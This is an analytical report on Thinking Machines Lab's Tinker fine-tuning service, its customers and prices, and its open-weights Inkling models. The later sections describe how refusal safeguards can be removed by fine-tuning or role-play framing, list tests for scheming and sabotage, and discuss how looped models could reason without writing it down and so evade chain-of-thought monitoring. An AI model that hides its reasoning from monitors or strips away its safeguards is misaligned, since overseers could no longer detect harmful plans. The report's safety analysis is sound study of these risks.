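Sharing would be of little use if adapters learned much less than full fine-tuning. John Schulman, the company's chief scientist, and his colleagues tested whether they do in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting, so a badly chosen rate would not make either method look worse than it was.

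On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which may explain why some earlier users found it disappointing.

The original LoRA paper recommended adding adapters only to the attention layers, which let a model relate one token to another. Schulman's team got much better results with adapters in the other large layers, which hold most of the parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters with 240 million parameters in those layers beat adapters with 250 million in the attention layers.

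In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The researchers say this is because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the scores. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number.

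LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on datasets too large for the adapter. In some tests, it also did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples, whatever the adapter's rank. Tinker's documentation suggests having at least as many adapter parameters as tokens in the training answers. By that rule, a rank-32 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B suits up to about 88 million answer tokens. A customer training a model on billions of tokens of text would do better with full fine-tuning, which Tinker did not offer as of July 2026.

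The company's advice on learning rates was also inconsistent. In the experiments, the factor was about ten across 14 models, but the documentation from late 2025 gave 32 for the smallest Llama model and 128 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Customers would be wise to test several rates.

Outside tests support the main result. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 started to fall behind. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the supervised and reinforcement-learning experiments on Qwen3-4B and found that LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning when data was limited, with a best learning rate about ten times as high. Both tests used fairly small datasets, where LoRA should do well, so they provide little evidence of how it performs near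 the limits of its capacity on a model as large as Inkling.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest library of open models, explains in its guide *LoRA Without Regret* how to reproduce the results with its own free software. Anyone with a GPU can therefore use the method, including Tinker's competitors.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Usually the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. But once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, its training has not covered the situation it is in. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training on the student's own attempts, but the student learns only whether the final answer was right, not where it went wrong.

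On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher grades every token in it. The penalty for a token is

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is 2.3. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the penalty is −0.18, a small reward. The goal of training is to reduce the average penalty over the student's own output, which is called the reverse KL divergence. Running the teacher takes fairly little compute because it only scores the student's answer instead of generating one.

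Kevin Lu and colleagues tested the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. They estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach the same score. The higher figure includes the computing needed for the teacher model to write the examples.

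The saving is somewhat uncertain because Lu's team extrapolated the larger job's score from the trend and never ran the job itself. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points equal three problems. The best supporting evidence comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which had already reported 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

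A second experiment is closer to what a business customer would want. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Thinking Machines' internal documents to answer questions about the company. The model learned the facts but got worse at following instructions. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore that ability.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
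|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained only on documents | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost ability and improved the model's answers about the company. The final model still got more than half of those questions wrong, so it would not have been a dependable assistant. The loss of ability is also a risk for Tinker's customers, because using LoRA for the document training did not prevent it.

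Other researchers have since found that the method can fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that it works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already learned. A higher-scoring teacher is not enough. Fu, Huang and colleagues also studied typical failures and ways to fix them. A customer could therefore pay to use a large teacher model and see little improvement.

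Thinking Machines made on-policy distillation easy to use but did not invent it, and it credits earlier work by several groups. Others have also made the method easy to use. By 7 November 2025, *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Tang, 2025) had provided complete scripts for running it in a free training system.

### Bridgewater and Mantic

The best-documented customer is Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund. Its analysts spend much of their time deciding which news articles and company documents are worth reading. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, compares a fine-tuned model with general ones on six such tasks.

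Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only described the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised that to the mid-70s. The best of these models, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%. Bridgewater's own model, a version of Qwen3-235B trained on Tinker, reached 84.7% and cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

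Bridgewater first bought labels for its training data from people who were not investors, and many of the labels were wrong. It trained a model on them and then looked for examples where the model's answers still differed from the labels. It sent only those examples to its experts, which saved them a lot of time.

Bridgewater also changed the training method repeatedly. A standard form of reinforcement learning missed the firm's 80% target. Training on one task at a time in rotation improved accuracy by 12.1% compared with mixing the tasks together, and using a different error measure improved accuracy by 10.1% compared with the standard one. Bridgewater then used on-policy distillation, replacing the teacher whenever the student reached a new best score. A service that only accepted uploaded data would probably not have allowed these changes, so Bridgewater's experience is good evidence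 for Tinker's design.

The Bridgewater result is weaker evidence that most companies should train their own models. Better prompts, which required no training, produced most of the improvement from 50%. The 13.8-fold saving covers only the cost of running the model, not the experts' time or the training. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies also have an interest in the result, which comes from their own evaluation. The published comparison does not include the stronger general models released since June.

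Mantic, a start-up that forecasts world events, described its work in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* in March 2026. The company used Tinker to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on roughly 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a given date. The model scored better when it gave a higher probability to what happened.

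Mantic tested the fine-tuned model on questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. On a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test. Its mistakes also differed from those of the general models, so it was useful in combination with them, and it supplied two of the five forecasts in the best mix. Without Mantic's own research system, training added only about 3 points instead of 7.

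The model could have learned something about the tested events from related training questions, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the tournament. Mantic says the test questions were not in the training data, but it does not describe a check for related ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL*, a later recipe for Tinker users, avoids this weakness by training only on events that ended before a cut-off date and testing on later ones.

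### Prices and revenue

Tinker charges separately for reading input, writing output and training. The table lists prices per million tokens from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* in autumn 2026. The last column gives the training cost of the insurer's job, which uses 15 million tokens. Active parameters are those that a model uses for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input | Output | Training | Insurer's job |
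|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.74 | $11 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $23 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | $84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 | $99 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, long-context version | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $480 |

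For most companies, such a job would cost far less than the staff time to prepare the data. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate many answers for each training step.

Tinker's prices give customers a strong reason to choose Thinking Machines' own models. The company's Inkling 2 Small has the same number of active parameters as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but training the Qwen model costs more than four times as much. Thinking Machines may run its own model more efficiently, accept a lower margin on it, or both. It also lists several of Nvidia's Nemotron models at a temporary 50% discount.

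*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines raised input and output prices by about 50% and training prices by about 10% on 17 July 2026, citing the cost of computing. A shortage of GPUs therefore affects Tinker's customers as well as the company's researchers.

Estimates of Thinking Machines' revenue differ widely. TechCrunch reported in September that it was more than $100 million a year, while PYMNTS cites a report from the same month that gave annualised revenue as "at least a few hundred million dollars". Both could be true, since TechCrunch's figure is a minimum. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that annualised revenue was between $125 million and $175 million in the autumn. Thinking Machines has not published a figure, and none of these accounts separates Tinker from any other income. Fortune (2026) describes Tinker as the source of the company's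 revenue and says the company does not aim to make money from Inkling itself.

FutureSearch forecasts annualised revenue of $360 million at the end of 2027, with an 80% chance that it will be between $130 million and $1.05 billion. In the earlier example, owning and powering a gigawatt costs about $9.7 billion a year. If the company spent all its revenue on computing, $360 million would pay for about 37 megawatts and $1.05 billion for about 108.

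### The business case for customisation

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that the market for custom models was small because the tools were poor, not because fine-tuning had little value. If so, a cheap and reliable service should create much of its own demand. Tinker reached at least $100 million in annualised revenue within a year of launch, which supports this argument, but Thinking Machines has not said how many customers come back after a first experiment.

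Sacra lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face and Nvidia among the companies with platforms that rival Tinker. Nvidia and Google also supply Thinking Machines. The large cloud companies already hold many customers' data and can sell fine-tuning as one service among hundreds, so they do not need to make much profit from it.

Customers can also rent a GPU and run the training themselves. Huynh calculates that training an 8-billion-parameter model this way costs about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 on Tinker before the July increase. He estimates that renting becomes cheaper once a customer keeps its GPU busy 40% to 50% of the time. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs and so benefits from the comparison, but he concedes that Tinker is better for very large models, which need many linked machines. He also warned in July that Tinker had no public SOC 2 report, an independent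 security audit that many large companies require from suppliers.

A more serious threat is that general models keep improving. A company might spend months preparing data, only for the next general model to do the job just as well with a good prompt. Bridgewater argues that other developers could not train on its experts' judgement because it was never public. It found that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 but was only slightly more accurate on its tasks. The argument is reasonable for private judgements that people find hard to put into words, but weaker for coding or general writing, where developers already have huge amounts of data. Two model versions are also too few to establish a trend.

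Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's model, Inkling, as a good base for customisation but "not the strongest overall model available today". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. To show how easy fine-tuning could become, Thinking Machines had Inkling write and run a job on Tinker in which it trained itself to avoid the letter "e". If models can reliably do this for more useful tasks, customers will need fewer specialists and will find it easier to rewrite their programs for a competitor's service.

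Customers can already move a finished model easily by downloading its adapter and running it on another company's machines. To train elsewhere, they would have to rewrite their training programs, which depend on Tinker's operations. Being able to move models makes it easier for customers to leave, but it also makes Tinker safer to try. This matters because Thinking Machines regularly retires models. It withdrew the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B on 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before Bridgewater published its results with a Qwen3-235B model.

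Thinking Machines has started to compete for the work of running models after training, with a test version of a service that runs only its own models. Inkling costs $1.00 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens on the service. Doubleword's *Inkling* lists similar prices, $1.20 and $4.00, for another company's version. Doubleword stopped offering the model on 30 October 2026 and recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead, without giving a reason.

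Tinker is also more likely to fill a large data centre by running models for users than by fine-tuning them. The insurer's job on Inkling would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems ran at a tenth of their 16-bit peak, they could complete nearly three million such jobs a day. Reinforcement learning and distillation need much more computing, but demand for fine-tuning would still have to grow enormously to use more than a small part of the gigawatt. Most of the capacity would have to go to training the company's own models or running models for large numbers of users.

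## The Inkling models and the decision to release their weights

Thinking Machines released four models of its own between July and November 2026, and anyone may download their weights. The first, Inkling, was well behind the best models at the time. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, did much better, and in November it was on course to be the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China on a widely used index. The company built these models with far less computing power than the Nvidia agreement would provide. A full gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems could do the calculations for Inkling's main training stage in a few hours.

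### The four models

All four are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | At launch |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | At launch |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Later in November |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | At launch |

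Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small, so the names are not a reliable guide to size. Inkling 2 Mini also uses more computation per token than its active parameter count suggests, because it runs its middle layers three times for every token. The count is 5.4 billion if each repeated use of a weight is counted separately.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. But according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the 16-bit version of Inkling needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, so most individuals can't run it. Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

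Shortly before Inkling, the company also previewed its "interaction models", which let people work with an AI by voice and video in real time. It designed Inkling to do the slower reasoning behind them, which is one reason Inkling accepts sound as well as text and images. The second generation does not accept sound, and PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026) points out that the company did not explain the change.

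### How Thinking Machines trained Inkling

Inkling has 66 layers. In all but the first two, a small network called a router directs each token to some of the layer's 256 experts, which are separate blocks of weights. It works in three steps:

1. The router gives every expert a score for the token.
2. The six experts with the highest scores process the token, along with two shared experts that process every token.
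3. The layer adds up the eight results, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Only 4.2% of the parameters are therefore active for any one token. During training, the system adjusts the router's scores to spread tokens across the experts, because experts that receive few tokens learn little. The design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

Inkling can take in up to about a million tokens at once. To limit the computation this requires, 55 of its layers relate each token only to the most recent 512, while the other 11 can use the whole text. The model also has some less common features, such as small filters that mix information between neighbouring tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that Thinking Machines published no experiment isolating the effect of these filters, so it is unclear how much they help.

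Pretraining, the first stage, used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines began post-training by fine-tuning on example answers written by other open-weights models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The company said this step took a small fraction of the computing, but did not name the other models or say how many examples they supplied.

Inkling was still "trained from scratch," as the company says, because it did not start from anyone else's weights. But its initial behavior as an assistant came partly from a Chinese competitor, which could also have introduced political censorship. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that governments may censor. It reports that Cognition, an AI company with its own censorship test, found the model strongly resistant to censorship.

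Most of the remaining computing went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts over two long runs. The tasks included mathematics, coding, tool use and questions about images and sound.

Scoring is hard when a task has no single right answer. For written answers, one automated grader checked each response against a list of points that a good answer should contain. A model can inflate its score on such a check by listing every fact that might be relevant. Thinking Machines therefore added a second grader, which searched the web to check each factual claim and deducted points for those that failed the check.

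The company also trained Inkling to judge how confident it should be. It used real-world questions with known outcomes and scoring rules that give a model the best average score when it reports the probability it actually estimates. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If events of a certain type occur 70% of the time, a model that always forecasts 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that always forecasts 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. For short factual questions, the rewards favored answering only when the model was likely to be right.

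During training, Thinking Machines penalized Inkling for every token and varied the penalty between attempts. Inkling learned to adjust its effort according to an instruction in its prompt. On a test of command-line work, it matched Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra while using about a third as many tokens.

### Inkling against the best models of July

Thinking Machines' comparison supports its statement that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. For each test, the table shows the best open-weights model and the best closed model in that comparison. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, supplied the scores in the first three rows. For the other rows, Thinking Machines ran its own tests of Inkling and used some scores that rival developers had reported.

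| Test | Inkling | Best open-weights rival | Best closed model | Who tested Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions without tools | 29.7% | GLM 5.2, 40.1% | Claude Fable 5, 53.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.2% | Kimi K2.6, 91.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.6 Sol, 94.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional work (a rating) | 1,238 | GLM 5.2, 1,514 | Claude Fable 5, 1,760 | Artificial Analysis |
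| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 77.6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80.6% | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | Thinking Machines |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 63.8% | GLM 5.2, 82.7% | GPT 5.6 Sol, 89.5% | Thinking Machines |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 43.9% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 57.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.3% | Thinking Machines |
| IFBench, following instructions | 79.8% | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 81.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | Thinking Machines |

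Raschka warns against reading much into small gaps because the test conditions differed. For example, Thinking Machines ran Inkling on Terminal-Bench with its own software and gave it only a command line on SWE-bench Verified. But several gaps are far too large for these differences to explain. Inkling was competitive with the best closed models only at following instructions and forecasting.

Inkling scored 61.1 without web search on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events. That was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, just behind Grok 4.3 at 61.7 and ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.1. Thinking Machines ran the test on a different version of Inkling from the one it released.

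Inkling-Small came out two weeks after Inkling and nearly matched it with less than a third of the parameters. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Inkling-Small 40 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against 41 for Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna at 49 on the same version of the index.

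The smaller model benefited from starting later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the team improved the mix of training data, used Inkling as a teacher in on-policy distillation and then ran two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding. A preview from before those two weeks allows a comparison:

| Test | Preview, 15 July | Released model, 30 July | Inkling |
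|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.7% | 64.7% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.9% | 20.6% | 43.9% |

The extra training improved the model's coding but not its factual knowledge, which depends more on the number of parameters and on pretraining. A customer who wants to fine-tune a model for agent work could therefore save money with Inkling-Small, while one who needs broad knowledge of facts would do better with Inkling or with a search tool.

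### The second generation

In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. This was lower than Inkling's 41 in July only because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index. Inkling-Small scored 13 on the new version, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), so Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than its predecessor.

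The table compares the two models using results from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The hallucination rate measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly.

| Measure | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, agent tasks | 5% | 46% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, coding | 5% | 25% |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions | 12% | 29% |
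| Hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |
| Output tokens per index task | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per index task | $0.20 | $1.18 |

Some of this improvement comes from letting the model write four times as many tokens per task. The hallucination rate fell mainly because the model declines to answer more often, since its accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits more efficient pretraining and a single large reinforcement-learning run. The team trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of them, a grader judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed the tests.

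Artificial Analysis calculated that Inkling 2 Small would lead all open-weights models developed outside China once its weights were public. It also matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, at less than a sixth of the cost per task. But the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher on the index, with 32.6 to Inkling 2 Small's unrounded 30.6. The best models of the month were further ahead. In the company's own test of writing fast GPU code, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 of 69 tasks, the open-weights Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 60.5, and Inkling 2 Small solved about 54.

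PyTorchKR found that the model card contains 17 results missing from the announcement, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-bench Verified. Inkling 2 Small scored below two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on both tests. The same review found that the new model splits Korean text into about 31% more tokens than Inkling-Small does. Customers pay by the token, so this adds a cost that English benchmarks would not show.

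The results after fine-tuning matter more to the company's business than the rankings, because fine-tuning is what it sells. Thinking Machines trained both small models to analyse investments using public earnings calls. According to 智东西, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200, and it ended at a higher level. In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Qwen model by itself, writing the tests, preparing the data and fixing its own mistakes. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the Qwen model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. Both examples come from the company itself.

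Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) put its cost at $0.59 per task, a sixth of the Qwen model's. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task. A customer would need a reason other than price to choose Inkling 2 Mini, such as keeping data on its own computers or changing the weights.

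### The training runs and the gigawatt

By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations:

- 6 × 41 billion parameters × 45 trillion tokens = 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations
- One gigawatt of Vera Rubin at its 8-bit peak: 3.4 × 10²¹ operations a second
- Time at full speed: about 54 minutes
- Time at a third of full speed: about 2.7 hours

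If Thinking Machines ran the full gigawatt of hardware at a third of its peak speed for three months, it could do roughly 800 times as much computation as Inkling's pretraining required. A model on that scale would also need far more data and a team able to keep 196,000 GPUs working together, so the comparison illustrates the computing capacity in the agreement rather than predicting what the company will train.

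Thinking Machines reportedly completed one reinforcement learning run in nine days on 2,048 GPUs, about 1% of those 196,000. The GPUs were probably Blackwells, because the company trained both Inkling and Inkling-Small on GB300 NVL72 racks. Rubin GPUs are rated to train 3.5 times as fast as GB300 GPUs at four-bit precision, so by that measure the run needed the equivalent of about 0.3% of the gigawatt's capacity. Both percentages are rough because a model spends much of such a run generating answers, which depends heavily on memory speed.

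The run used about 442,000 GPU-hours. Even at $6 an hour, the top of the range of prices that would cover the cost of owning Vera Rubin machines, it would have cost less than $3 million. A lab also pays for pretraining, failed runs and many smaller experiments, but nothing Thinking Machines has released so far required a gigawatt.

Thinking Machines still has a reason to want more computing power. It reports that Inkling's reasoning improved log-linearly during reinforcement learning, meaning that each equal gain required multiplying the amount of training. If ten times as much training raises a score by five points, the next five points take a hundred times the original amount. On that pattern, a lab that couldn't increase its computing power that much would fall behind rivals that could. The company wrote in July that future models would "further push the scale of compute".

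### The case for and against releasing weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use the model, block those who misuse it and withdraw it altogether. The developer loses these controls over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the weights, so anyone who has the weights can also reverse those safeguards with more training.

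Thinking Machines accepts both points in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy it published after releasing its first two models. The policy cites research showing how shallow refusals can be. In one study, researchers removed refusals by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity. In another, researchers found that much of the safety training affected only the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that starts to comply is likely to continue.

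The company argues that releasing weights is still worthwhile because it lets people who know a field adapt a model to it directly, spreads the skill of training AI beyond a few labs, and allows outside researchers to examine a model properly. It points out that such researchers discovered the weakness of refusals by working with open weights.

The strength of this argument depends on what the model can do. The policy cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks. Defenders could use such a model to repair their systems, but attackers could use it to exploit the many systems still unrepaired. The company concludes that releasing all weights regardless of risk "is not a safe path forward".

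It proposes widening access in stages:

1. A limited group, such as people who defend computer systems, uses the model on the company's servers.
2. The public uses it there, while the company monitors for misuse.
3. Customers fine-tune it through a service such as Tinker, where the company can still cut them off.
4. Anyone may download the weights.

A model need not reach the last stage, but the policy sets no thresholds for the evidence that should let a model advance or the findings that should stop it. The company promises a more detailed framework later. Without it, outsiders cannot tell in advance which models the company would hold back.

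Axios notes that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and suggests that she may likewise now decide case by case whether to release weights.

### The safety tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines tested both first-generation models itself and gave four outside organisations early access.

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
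| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The company itself ran the most relevant test for open weights. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured what they could do. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weights models did. The test addresses the main objection to releasing the weights because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who uses specialist data to make the model better at a dangerous task, not just more willing to help with it.

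The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other open models already posed. That was reasonable for a model that trailed several open rivals on most tests. But comparing a model's risk with that of existing open models has a flaw as a general standard, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each adds little risk, but the total keeps growing. The company's policy partly addresses this: a finding of no new danger is "important but not sufficient", and the approach must change as the company's models near the frontier.

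The published refusal scores are mixed. On FORTRESS, which tests requests about weapons and violence, Inkling resisted 78.0% of harmful prompts and answered 95.9% of similar but harmless ones. The company said in July that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weights model it had compared, though Nemotron 3 Ultra was close behind at 77.6%. Two weeks later, the company's table for Inkling-Small included MiniMax M2.7, an open-weights Chinese model that resisted 86.3% of harmful prompts but also refused more of the harmless ones.

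Inkling-Small resisted 71.6%, down from 75.6% for the preview. The two weeks of coding training may have slightly weakened its refusals, but the company did not test this.

The model card also says that Inkling sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. It advises developers to add filters for the model's inputs and outputs. These filters protect the users of a well-run product, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm will leave them out.

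Outsiders have little information to check these conclusions against. Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling: Our open-weights model*, wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and that the accompanying document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". The criticism is fair, since the card's safety section is four paragraphs long and describes the tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but gives no scores. The later policy names the testers and explains the fine-tuning study, but it has no scores either.

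Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is even vaguer. Willison quotes its statement that the training data may include material covered by intellectual property rights. The section on synthetic data is one sentence, which confirms only that the company generates and uses such data. Willison was otherwise positive about Inkling, which he thought looked competitive with the open models from China.

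### The delay of Inkling 2 Small's weights

Thinking Machines first applied its staged approach to Inkling 2 Small. At launch on 5 November, customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker but could not download it or their own fine-tuned versions. The company intended to release the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished.

PyTorchKR could not find the weights on Hugging Face on 7 November. By 24 November, RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* listed 13 speed measurements from people's own hardware, including about 32 tokens a second on an Apple desktop computer. The delay therefore lasted less than three weeks.

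The pause gave the company a chance to change its mind, which it did not have with the first generation. But it had announced the intended week of release before the tests were complete, so it evidently did not expect them to find anything serious. A week or two of monitored use is also a short time to discover how people might misuse a model. This matters because Inkling 2 Small is much more capable than its predecessors, and the home measurements show that some individuals can run it without any company's servers.

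Inkling 2 Mini's weights were public on the day of the announcement, without the delay. That fits a policy based on risk, since the model scores well below Inkling 2 Small.

### How readable a looped model's reasoning is

Inkling 2 Mini raises a different safety question. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read those steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This monitoring works only if the model does its important reasoning in writing.

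An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers but runs 12 of them three times, so each token goes through 48 layer passes. *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (merve, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog, compares the effect to having more parameters. The comparison holds for reasoning but not for knowledge, because repeating a layer does not let it store more facts.

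The additional passes also let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. Raschka (2026) discussed this in September in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, after rumours that OpenAI's new model used a similar design and hid its reasoning.

To study this, Thinking Machines trained a research model that can run its loop different numbers of times, so that nothing else changes between tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports four main findings:

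- Without written reasoning, the model's "time horizon" rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Time horizons usually measure tasks by how long they take a person.
- On a test that requires many steps in sequence, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had used in training.
- The written reasoning became shorter with more passes but remained legible.
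- The model did not show an upward trend in tests of sabotage as the number of passes increased.

The first two findings support the concern about hidden reasoning. Looping more than doubled the length of task the model could do without writing out its reasoning, and an operator could extend that reasoning further by adding passes after training. The other two findings are more reassuring. A 37-second task leaves little room for an elaborate hidden plan, and the model still wrote its longer reasoning in a form people could follow. But readable reasoning may leave out steps the model worked out internally, and a much larger looped model might be able to do far more without writing.

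Reinforcement learning, like looping, can make a model's reasoning harder to read. Inkling's written reasoning gradually lost ordinary grammar during this training. Nobody had intended that, but the penalty on each token was enough to make the reasoning terse. Thinking Machines found it still comprehensible, though the same pressure would apply in a longer run.

All these findings come from the company's own tests of small models. The company has released the research model's weights, so others can repeat the experiments and try more passes.

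## Training and serving software built for Nvidia hardware

In their March agreement, Nvidia and Thinking Machines promised to work on "training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures". They do not appear to have published one for Vera Rubin, but work on the previous generation, Blackwell, shows what it would involve. Thinking Machines trains its models on racks of 72 linked GPUs and releases them in Nvidia's four-bit number format, and Nvidia publishes instructions for running them. The finished models also run on AMD's chips, so the lab probably depends on Nvidia more for training than for serving.

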